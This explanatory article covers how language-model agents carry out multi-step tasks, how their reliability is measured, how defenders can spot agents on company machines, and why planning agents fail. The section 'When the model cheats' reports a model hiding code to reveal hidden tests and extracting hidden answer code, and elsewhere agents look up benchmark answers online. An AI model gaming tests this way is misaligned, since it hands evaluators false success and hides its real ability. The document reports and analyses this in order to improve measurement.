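# Language-model agents on multi-step tasks: how reliably they work and how defenders can detect them

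## What is a language-model agent, and what traces does it leave?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out and returns the results to the model, repeating until the task ends. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. By itself it can answer a question or draft a letter, but it needs the agent's software to open a file or change a database record. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and test computer programs, are among the best-known agents, and organisations also use agents to process documents and answer customers.

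Users want to know how often an agent completes a long task correctly, while the people who defend a company's computers want to know whether an agent is running on them. Employees install agents without asking, and an intruder can install one too. Both answers depend on what an agent does at each step.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines an agent as a system in which the model directs its own process, and a workflow as one in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code. A script that has a model extract the amount from each invoice in a folder and saves the answers is a workflow, not an agent, however good the model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also define an agent by its loop of planning, acting and observing. Chess engines and self-driving cars run such loops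 too, as they point out, but each does one job, whereas a language model can be used for almost any.

### One task in about 20 steps

Suppose a company has invoices from five suppliers in one folder, with one file per supplier, some spreadsheets and some PDFs. One supplier writes its dates in an unusual format. Another bills in US dollars, while the company keeps its accounts in euros. A third has listed the same invoice twice. A clerk asks an agent to put every invoice into the company's accounts database, once each, in euros. A successful run takes about 20 steps, in which the agent lists the folder, reads the five files, looks up the layout of the database table, fetches an exchange rate, writes each supplier's rows, removes the duplicate and checks the totals.

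The agent runs on the clerk's laptop. Its model is a hosted model, which means that a provider runs it on its own servers and the laptop reaches it over the internet. On the laptop sits the scaffold, the software around the model that holds the prompt, the tools, the memory and the stopping rules. The prompt is everything the model receives as input for one call. A tool is an operation that the scaffold offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it takes; this agent has one tool for running commands on the laptop, one for querying the database and one for fetching web pages. (Engineers often say "harness" for the scaffold. Reid and colleagues keep "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, a distinction the invoice task can do without.)

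Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the request's three fields as an identifier, the tool's name and the tool's input. The result carries the same identifier, which links it to the request.

In step 1, the scaffold sends the model the first prompt, which contains much more than the clerk's sentence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account by an OpenAI engineer, reports that Codex also includes standing instructions, the list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions on the machine, and the current folder and command shell. In the invoice example, the model responds with a request to use the command tool to list the folder's contents. The scaffold runs the command and gets five file names.

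By step 8 the agent has read all five files and the layout of the database table. The scaffold sends the original prompt again, followed by the seven earlier requests and their results, including the text of every invoice. The model returns a request for the web tool with the address of a site that publishes exchange rates, and the scaffold fetches the page. The scaffold has now sent the first supplier's file, which the agent read in step 2, to the provider six times.

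In step 9, the model returns a request for the database tool, with a command to insert the first supplier's rows. The scaffold passes the command on, and the database rejects it because the dates are in the wrong format. The scaffold appends the error message to the history, flagged as an error, and calls the model again. The model then returns the same insertion with the dates rewritten. The programmer who built the scaffold did not have to foresee this error, which is the practical advantage of an agent over a workflow.

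Each round, from the model call to the result, is one step. The loop ends when the model sends the clerk an ordinary message with no tool request, or when it reaches a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of steps. A run's trajectory is the full record of its actions and results, in order. A model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call, known as its context window, so a long enough trajectory won't fit. Bolin writes that when Codex nears this limit, it replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

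### Reacting and planning

The agent in the example is a reactive agent, meaning it chooses only its next action, based on what it has just observed. It fetched an exchange rate in step 8 because dollar amounts had turned up in one of the files; it had not decided to do so in step 1. The 20-step sequence above is a description after the fact, which the agent never wrote down.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design, and its name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier systems either had a model reason without looking anything up or had it output actions without reasoning. ReAct interleaves the two. In the paper's notation, the agent at time *t* has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from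 L is a "thought", which changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but is added to the context that later choices can draw on. In the invoice run, a thought before step 8 might note that one supplier bills in dollars and that the database requires euros. Yao and colleagues trained no new model for the basic method. They put one to six example trajectories written by people in the prompt, and the model continued in the same pattern.

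A planning agent writes a sequence of steps towards the goal before or while acting, and may revise it. Given the invoices, it would start with a call that produces only a plan: read all the files, note each supplier's date format and currency, fetch the rates, insert the rows supplier by supplier, remove duplicates, compare the totals. The scaffold then works through the list. (Reid and colleagues attach a useful caution to the verb "plan": it means that the model produces output which people would associate with planning if a person had produced it, and implies nothing about human-like intent.)

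How a planning agent responds when the database rejects the dates depends on its type. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) distinguish four types in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* An agent with a predefined plan fixes every step beforehand and never replans, so it can't add a date conversion that the plan left out. A sequential planner executes one step, looks at the outcome and updates the rest of the plan, so it could add a conversion before it reaches the other four suppliers. A hierarchical planner splits the task into subgoals, perhaps one per supplier, and hands them to separate workers. A search planner writes several candidate plans, executes each of them and picks the most promising trajectory. It fits the invoice task badly unless each candidate gets its own copy of the database, since rows from the plans it didn't pick would otherwise stay in the accounts.

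A reactive agent can change direction after any result, but it calls the model at every step with the whole history attached. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such agents as short-sighted and liable to get stuck in loops. An agent that plans once at the start makes fewer calls and can run independent steps in parallel, but an early failure can invalidate the rest of the plan.

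Most practical designs mix the two. The usual hybrid, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes, plans at the top level and reacts within each item of the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) similarly says that the part that executes a plan can be anything from a simple program that runs down the list to a complete ReAct agent that receives one item as its goal. Codex also mixes them, but differently. Bolin lists a tool for updating the task plan alongside the one that runs commands, so writing or changing a plan is an ordinary action in the loop. Even in the original ReAct, a thought could set out or amend a plan. The two labels therefore describe how an agent chooses its next action at a given moment better than they classify products.

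### What the run leaves behind, and who can see it

A 20-step task takes 21 calls to the model, one per step and one for the closing message. Codex sends the whole history with each call, and Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If every step added one unit of text, the 21 calls would carry 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units of history, compared with 20 if each unit were sent once. OpenAI's interface lets a scaffold refer back to an earlier reply instead, but Codex does not use this option, partly so that the provider need not store the conversation. The replies arrive as a stream of small pieces while the model is still generating them.

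The scaffold runs as a process on the laptop and starts other processes, such as a command shell to list the folder and perhaps a Python interpreter to read the PDFs. The files left on the disk include the agent's program and settings, any temporary file of converted amounts and, if the scaffold keeps one, a log of the trajectory. The laptop also makes two network connections, one to the database and one to the exchange-rate site.

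Four parties can each see part of this.

| Party | What it can see of the invoice run | What stays out of its sight |
|---|---|---|
| An observer on the network | Encrypted connections from the laptop to the provider and the exchange-rate site; the size, direction and timing of the data | The text inside the connections; which program on the laptop opened them |
| The owner of the machine | The processes, the files and which process holds which connection | The text of the calls, unless the scaffold logs it; anything on the provider's servers |
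| The service being visited | The requests that reach it: one page view at the exchange-rate site, rows inserted and deleted at the database | The clerk's request, the prompt and the other steps |
| The model's provider | The full text of the prompt, the invoices, every tool request and every result | Whatever the laptop does that the scaffold does not report |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Here the company owns the laptop, the office network and the database. When the clerk works from home, the company can no longer monitor the network. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, lists this gap among the main limits of watching for agents on the network.

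Small design choices also change which party holds the traces. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and page fetching, on its own servers. If the agent used such a tool in step 8, the exchange-rate site would receive its request from Anthropic's infrastructure, and neither the company's network nor the laptop would show a connection to the site. Some agents run entirely in a provider's cloud, and Canale and Soulis leave these out of their study because they never touch the laptop. Other agents reach their model through an aggregator, a company that resells many providers' models behind one address. The network observer then sees only the aggregator's name, and the text of the calls passes through the aggregator on its way to the provider.

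A local model changes the traces most. Its files are stored on the machine, or in the program, that uses it, so the 21 calls never leave the laptop and no provider receives the invoices. The database and the exchange-rate site would receive the same requests as before. The machine's owner could also find the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model and account for most of its size on disk and in memory.

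### Capability and reliability

A second run on the same five files may leave different traces from the first. To write each piece of text, the model assigns probabilities to many candidates, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One run may read the PDFs first, while another may insert the rows before looking for duplicates. Every later choice depends on the history, so a small early difference can grow and sometimes change the outcome.

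That is why an agent's capability and reliability need to be assessed separately. Capability is whether it can succeed at a task under given conditions, and reliability is whether it succeeds every time. Suppose the clerk ran the invoice agent ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the database, and seven runs ended with every row correct. The agent would be capable of the task but not reliable enough to leave unattended. A plain script that handled only the two tidiest spreadsheets, refused every other file, and got those two right in all ten runs would be far less capable, but reliable within its range. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the two should be separated because gains in capability do not automatically bring gains in reliability.

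Where the failures occur also matters. If the agent always fails on the supplier with the odd dates, the clerk has to do only that file by hand. If the three bad runs go wrong in three different places, the clerk has to check all five files after every run, which removes most of the reason for using the agent. The success rate is seven in ten in both cases, so measuring reliability takes repeated runs of the same task and a record of where each failure occurred.

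## How reliable are agents on multi-step tasks today?

The invoice task takes about 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them can leave the accounts wrong. If each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and the agent never repairs one, then a whole run succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. That is 36% when *p* is 95% and 82% when *p* is 99%. To get nine runs in ten entirely right, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

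The assumptions behind this arithmetic are all doubtful, though people often use it to explain why agents fail at long tasks. Agents do repair mistakes, as the invoice agent did when the database rejected its dates. Steps also differ in difficulty, since an agent almost never fails to list a folder but may miss a duplicate invoice. Mistakes also come in clusters. An agent that reads a supplier's 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March will get every row from that supplier wrong. When errors are concentrated in a few runs, more runs are free of error than the formula predicts for the same number of mistakes.

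Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when people apply it to whole runs. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of k repeated runs succeed. (Pass@k usually means that at least one of the k runs succeeds.) In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, an agent handles requests from simulated customers. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. If each run had an independent 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only about 2% (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02).

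The gap arises because 61% is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the agent always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and succeeded 48% of the time on the rest. Its pass@1 would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 61%. Its pass^8 would be just over 25%, almost all of it from the easy quarter. The real difficulties surely didn't split so neatly, but any variation in difficulty makes pass^k higher than pass@1 raised to the power k.

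### Running the same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how consistent agents are when they repeat a task. The final version of their study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 (the preprint covered 14). Each agent attempted each task five times, using tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, the group used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

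Where the provider allowed it, the group set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text. The runs still differed. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the changing load on the provider's servers can alter a reply.

The study has twelve metrics in four groups.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the mix of actions, in the order of actions, and in cost and time |
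| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and how bad the breach is |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three rows. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

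Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. For each task, the group computes (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the observed success rate over the five runs, then averages over tasks. With five yes-or-no runs, the per-task term can take only three values, and in the preprint it could take only two.

| Successes in five runs | Term in the final version | Term in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
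| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 0 |

The preprint's formula divided the variance of the runs by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), the largest variance that a task with that success rate can have, and subtracted the result from 1. But it used the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of runs. With five yes-or-no outcomes, that makes the ratio 5/4 whenever the runs disagree, whatever the split. The term was then −0.25, which the code raised to 0, so the old score was just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The published scores support this. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, as it stood in March 2026, all 13 agents' outcome-consistency scores are multiples of 1/26, as expected with 26 tasks that each count as 1 or 0.

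Four outside readers noticed the error. In Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint, outcome consistency ranges from 30% to 75%. In late November 2026, the range was 55% to 87% in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the group updates. Much of this apparent improvement comes from the new formula.

On the corrected metric, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because by chance some tasks will split four to one or have the same result every time. The metric also gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9% of answers right) and the most accurate (79.2%) both score 0.84 for outcome consistency.

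Accuracy and outcome consistency together give pass^2, the share of pairs of runs on the same task in which both succeed. With five runs per task, pass^2 equals accuracy minus 0.31 times (1 − outcome consistency). The most accurate agent on the November tracker has an accuracy of 80.0% and an outcome consistency of 0.85, so its pass^2 is about 75%. When one of its runs succeeds, a second run on the same task also succeeds about 94% of the time. Another agent on the list, with an accuracy of 50.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.55, has a pass^2 of about 36% and repeats its successes only 72% of the time. The best current agents are thus fairly consistent on tasks they can do at all, but a 94% repeat rate is still far below what unattended bookkeeping needs.

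The steps agents take vary more from run to run than the outcomes do. Agents choose much the same mix of actions each time but put them in a different order. On the November tracker, consistency scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, has an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. Its GAIA score for cost and time is also 0.61, which means that these typically varied by about half their average between runs of the same question.

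Most agents lost little accuracy when the group made API calls, logins and tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, though many still lost some when the instructions were reworded. Agents are worse at detecting their own failures, which the group tested by asking them after each task how confident they were. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. Discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 on the tracker, where guessing would give 0.5. The clerk therefore could not rely on the agent's confidence to decide which of its ten runs to check.

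### Is reliability really lagging?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. Their findings partly support this. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem.

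The comparison of how fast accuracy and reliability improve is weaker, because even inaccurate agents get high reliability scores. The least accurate agent on the November tracker succeeds on one task in six and still scores 0.69 for reliability, while the top score is 0.87. This narrow range partly explains why the reliability trend looks flat. The four most reliable agents are also the four most accurate, so the two measures are still related to some extent.

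In *New Paper*, the Princeton group lists three doubts about its own work. First, its choice of metrics is partly subjective, although it fixed the list before running the experiments. Second, reliability might stop mattering if accuracy got high enough. The group thinks this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy in high-stakes work without supervision, and that agents are not on course for it. Third, a straight line through the existing scores would reach full reliability in about three years. The group rejects that projection on the reasonable guess that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

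On GAIA, the scaffold also gave agents access to a folder that held the right answers, and many agents went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. These leaks made some older accuracy scores too high, while a missing component made some too low by causing every task with an Excel file to fail. The group has since fixed both problems. Each benchmark still uses only one scaffold, and the group has not yet tested products such as Claude Code and Codex in this way.

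Agent rankings deserve particular caution. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, the order of agents changes with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge. A higher-ranked agent may only be better suited to the tasks tested.

### What happens as tasks get longer

Khanal and colleagues varied task length systematically, which the Princeton study did not. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need into short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (over 2 hours). Ten models with publicly downloadable weights attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. Across all models, pass@1 with the basic ReAct loop was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium, 51%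 on long and 52% on very long.

The type of work mattered more than how long the task took. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for finished subtasks, and the average scores differed sharply among the three fields.

| Field | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

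The likely reason is the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. The invoice task closely resembles the study's medium document tasks, in which the agent merges several files that have different layouts and date formats and contain duplicate rows. Success on document tasks also depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3 passed 94% of the long and very long ones, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, passed 7%.

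Performance on short tasks was a poor guide to performance on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the best pass@1 on short tasks, 95%, but fell to 67% on very long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both scored about 75% on short tasks, but on very long tasks Llama scored 55% and Qwen scored 34%.

The results in Khanal and colleagues' study don't settle whether agents' success falls faster or slower than compounding would predict. They say it falls faster, citing Qwen3 30B. Treating a long task as four short ones predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33% for that model, and it scored 22%. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts, some by a wide margin. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 63% against a predicted 30%. At the medium length, treated as two short tasks, the results are split about evenly above and below the prediction. The long-task comparison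 also depends on the assumption that a long task is equivalent to four short ones.

Their explanation is also doubtful. They attribute the extra failures to correlated errors, in which a confused agent stays confused. But if the error rate per step is fixed, correlation makes runs without errors more common, as the date example showed. A more likely explanation is that the long tasks are harder from the first step. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it finished the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and an agent that fails so early has had little time to accumulate errors.

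The study recommends splitting a long task into short ones and restarting the agent for each, arguing that overall success would then approach the short-task rate. But splitting improves success only if something checks each piece and repeats the ones that fail. Otherwise, if a very long task becomes four short ones, all four must succeed, and DeepSeek V3's 92.9% success rate on short tasks becomes 74%, below the 80% it achieved on very long tasks left whole.

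### Variance, meltdowns and memory

Khanal and colleagues propose a "variance amplification factor", the variance of success on the two longer groups of tasks divided by the variance on the two shorter ones. They interpret a high value as a sign of capability. The four strongest models score between 2.37 and 2.60, and the other six score 1.26 or less. But the factor mostly follows from the pass rates, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. Variance therefore grows when a pass rate falls from 94% to 83%, towards 50%, and shrinks when it falls from 32% to 14%, away from 50%. Qwen3 32B passed 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones, and those two rates give 1.26, the published value. The same calculation gives 2.4 for MiniMax M2.5, whose published value is 2.60. The factor adds little to the two pass rates, and it can't show whether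 the same tasks fail each time, which a user needs to know.

Khanal and colleagues describe a meltdown as the point at which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent results. To detect one automatically, they compute the entropy of the tools used in the last five tool calls, which is higher when the calls are spread more evenly over different tools. The entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of calls that went to tool *i*. They record a meltdown when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

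If all five calls go to one tool, the entropy is 0. Two tools give at most 0.97 bits, three at most 1.52, four give 1.92 and five give 2.32. An agent therefore has to use at least four different tools in five calls to reach the threshold. An agent that repeats the same call, the usual picture of a stuck agent, scores 0 and is never counted, but an orderly invoice agent that lists a folder, reads a file, fetches an exchange rate and writes out the result would be. The study's software also stops any run that repeats an identical call three times within six steps, so the tightest loops end early.

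This affects how to interpret one of the study's main results. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, which did best on very long tasks, also had the highest meltdown rates there, 19% and 13%, while most weaker models had none. Khanal and colleagues explain that strong models try ambitious strategies, which sometimes lead them to call one tool again and again with small changes. But a run like that has low entropy, so their measure would miss it. The result may only show that stronger models use a greater variety of tools on long tasks, and weak models may get stuck just as often or more.

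The second scaffold let the agent save notes in a notebook, which the software included in full in every later prompt. On the long and very long tasks, Khanal and colleagues rate four models as unaffected by the notebook, six as worse off and none as better off. The largest losses in partial credit were for Kimi K2.5 (0.14) and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model (0.13). Each note uses a step, and the growing notebook takes up space in every call. Both matter more than usual here, because the software capped each run at 70 steps and 120,000 tokens (pieces of text) of input. The result is evidence against this simple notebook under tight limits, but much weaker evidence against memory in general.

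The study also leaves out every proprietary model and predicts that those would do better than the ten it tested.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures progress by task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. The tasks are mostly software work, and METR estimates both horizons from a single curve fitted to the model's results on all of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

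The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to an employer who wants an agent to work alone, and it is far shorter. METR first measured GPT-5 with a version of its test that it has since replaced, and found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

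The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model of how the 50% and 80% horizons relate. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its chance of success falls with task length *t* as e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the failure rate. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Success is 50% at *t* = ln 2/λ = 0.693/λ and 80% at *t* = ln 1.25/λ = 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 of the 50% horizon for every agent.

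| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

The model fails for all three, and fails worst for the newest. Across these three 2025 language models, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by seven minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on some very long tasks but failed on some short ones.

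Differences between tasks could explain this, as they explained the τ-bench gap. If an agent always failed on 16% of tasks, whatever their length, and had a constant failure rate on the rest, its ratio would be 0.094, almost exactly that of Claude Opus 4.5. Other assumptions would fit just as well, and data from three models aren't enough to decide between them. The data do show that no fixed factor converts a 50% horizon into an 80% one, and that a model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours may be dependable only on tasks of under half an hour.

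The estimates are rough, and they get rougher as models improve. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. The next month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* called even the larger set "nearly saturated".

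### When the model cheats

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI let METR test before release, is also uncertain because the model cheated on some tasks. METR (2026) counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. An agent would be doing something similar in the invoice task if it made the totals match by changing the figures it was supposed to check them against.

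Estimating a time horizon requires scoring every run as a success or a failure, and a run in which the model cheats is neither. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of similar length, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% if they are left out. So its 50% horizon is below that length under the first rule and above it under the other two. No rule is obviously right. The model might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it tried, so counting every cheat as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving the cheats out keeps only the tasks where it found no loophole or did not use one. METR also has to detect the cheating before it can apply any rule, and it believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts can affect how often models cheat.

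The Princeton group saw a milder form of the same problem when agents looked up GAIA's answers online. This matters for measuring reliability because a cheating run can look like a clean success in the final score, and only someone who reads the trajectory will see the difference.

METR has since relied on other tests. It based its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published as a summary (METR, 2026), on five tasks run over ten business days, including a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) moved the checks on time horizons to an appendix of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

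Some critics think the horizons are misleading even when METR measures them well. Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He points to OpenAI's records of real work inside the company, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His evidence is thin too, because OpenAI chose what to measure and publish, and five months is a short period. But it concerns real work, where tasks depend on other people and nobody has written down the right answer in advance. Lee makes the same point about METR's tasks.

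## Why do agents that make a plan still fail?

An agent can fail despite having a plan because the model writes the plan before it has seen most of the task, and the agent still has to carry out each step, notice when one fails and change the rest of the plan. In the invoice task, it could leave the currency conversion out of the plan, or plan the conversion correctly and then mark it as done after fetching an error page instead of an exchange rate. A written plan should still help on a long task, because it keeps the goal in view as the history of the run grows.

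Three studies from 2026 recorded where such runs go wrong. In one, agents looked up a fictional shop's records. In the other two, agents tested computer security, where most steps depend on the one before.

### A test with 1,665 tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 tasks about the records of an imaginary retailer. Each task gives the agent some information and asks for something that takes several look-ups to find. To find out whether a customer got a refund, for example, an agent might have to go from the customer's number to an order, from the order to a return request, and from there to the status of the refund. The real tasks are longer, and the shortest solution to each takes five to nine calls to different tools.

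The agent does not get a list of the tools. On each of up to 100 turns, it can search for tools, call one it has found, or give its answer. It can search forwards, by asking what it could look up with the information it has, or backwards, by asking which tools return the information it needs. An answer counts only if a tool call has produced that kind of information, which rules out lucky guesses.

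Only 185 of the tools are ordinary working ones. Each of these has five inferior copies, whose descriptions disclose that they are outdated or unreliable, and three substitutes that appear only when the experimenters block the original. That makes nine versions of each tool, or 1,665 in all. (PlanBench, an older benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, had models write out complete plans for puzzles such as stacking blocks, with no tools to find and none that could fail.)

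Liu and colleagues ran ten models, at first with nothing blocked.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63% | 31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52% | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3% | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3% | 12 |

The other three, all smaller models, solved 1% or fewer. The margin of error for the top five is about five percentage points either way. The scores will soon be out of date, but the kinds of failure behind them will probably stay relevant for longer.

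### Plans that never reach the goal

Some agents never find a route to the answer. Qwen3 8B, one of the small models, solved none of the 327 tasks. Liu and colleagues also gave it 185 one-step tasks, in which a single tool leads straight from what the agent knows to what it needs, and it solved 86% of those. If a long task were a chain of such steps, the compounding formula would predict 47% success on five-step tasks (0.86⁵) and 26% on nine-step tasks. Errors on individual steps therefore can't explain why the model solved none of the 327 tasks. It could use the tools but couldn't work out which intermediate facts it needed.

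The weaker models also searched almost entirely forwards. Llama 3.1 8B made about 17 forward searches for every backward one, and Qwen3 14B about 14. A forward search shows an agent what it could do next, but not whether that brings it closer to the goal. Models that made a larger share of backward searches solved more tasks (correlation 0.80). But there were only ten models, and they differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that telling a weak model to search backwards would help.

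Stronger models can also write plans that don't achieve their goal. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, which means trying to break into a computer, with permission, to find its weaknesses. In three exploratory runs on a long practice exercise, an agent using Claude Opus 5 created 56 to 59 tasks per run. Nearly all of them surveyed the target or tested something the survey had found. In the final records, two runs have no tasks that tried to exploit a weakness, and the third has four, all of which failed. All three runs reached their limit of 60 decisions without success.

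The agent stayed busy throughout those runs. It never repeated a task exactly, and it returned to something it had already examined only after finding new evidence. An invoice agent would fail in the same way if it kept examining the five files in more and more detail and never wrote a row to the database.

### When the environment contradicts the plan

A sound plan can still depend on a tool that turns out not to work. To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote software that finds every valid chain of tool calls for a task, then disables enough tools to leave only one chain, or occasionally two, so the task remains solvable. When the agent searches for a disabled tool, it finds three substitutes instead. One returns an error message. Another returns a nonsensical value with no error, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund. The third does a related but different job, and its description is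 accurate.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when nothing was blocked and around 30% when only one chain was left. When that chain was the longest one, GPT-5.4 solved 11.4%. The other three models tested with blocking also did worse as fewer chains remained.

The 11.4% reflects two difficulties, since the agent has to notice that its usual route is unavailable and the remaining route takes more steps. Even when nothing was blocked, accuracy fell as the shortest solution got longer, so some of the drop would have occurred even if agents replanned perfectly. The fall to 30% better isolates the effect of a broken tool on a plan, though that setting can also lengthen the route.

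Agents also leave a good route when every tool works. Liu and colleagues count a tool call as progress if it yields a new value that some valid chain needs. They use the term "irrecoverable drift" for cases where an agent makes some progress, then makes a call that gives it nothing useful, and never makes progress again. When no tools were blocked, this happened in 72% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

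In failed runs, agents had already found a tool that would have helped before they made 78% of their useless calls. About three-quarters of those calls went to tools from the agent's most recent searches, while the tool it needed was often one it had found earlier. In 42.5% of cases, a useful tool turned up again in later searches, but agents still often failed to pick it.

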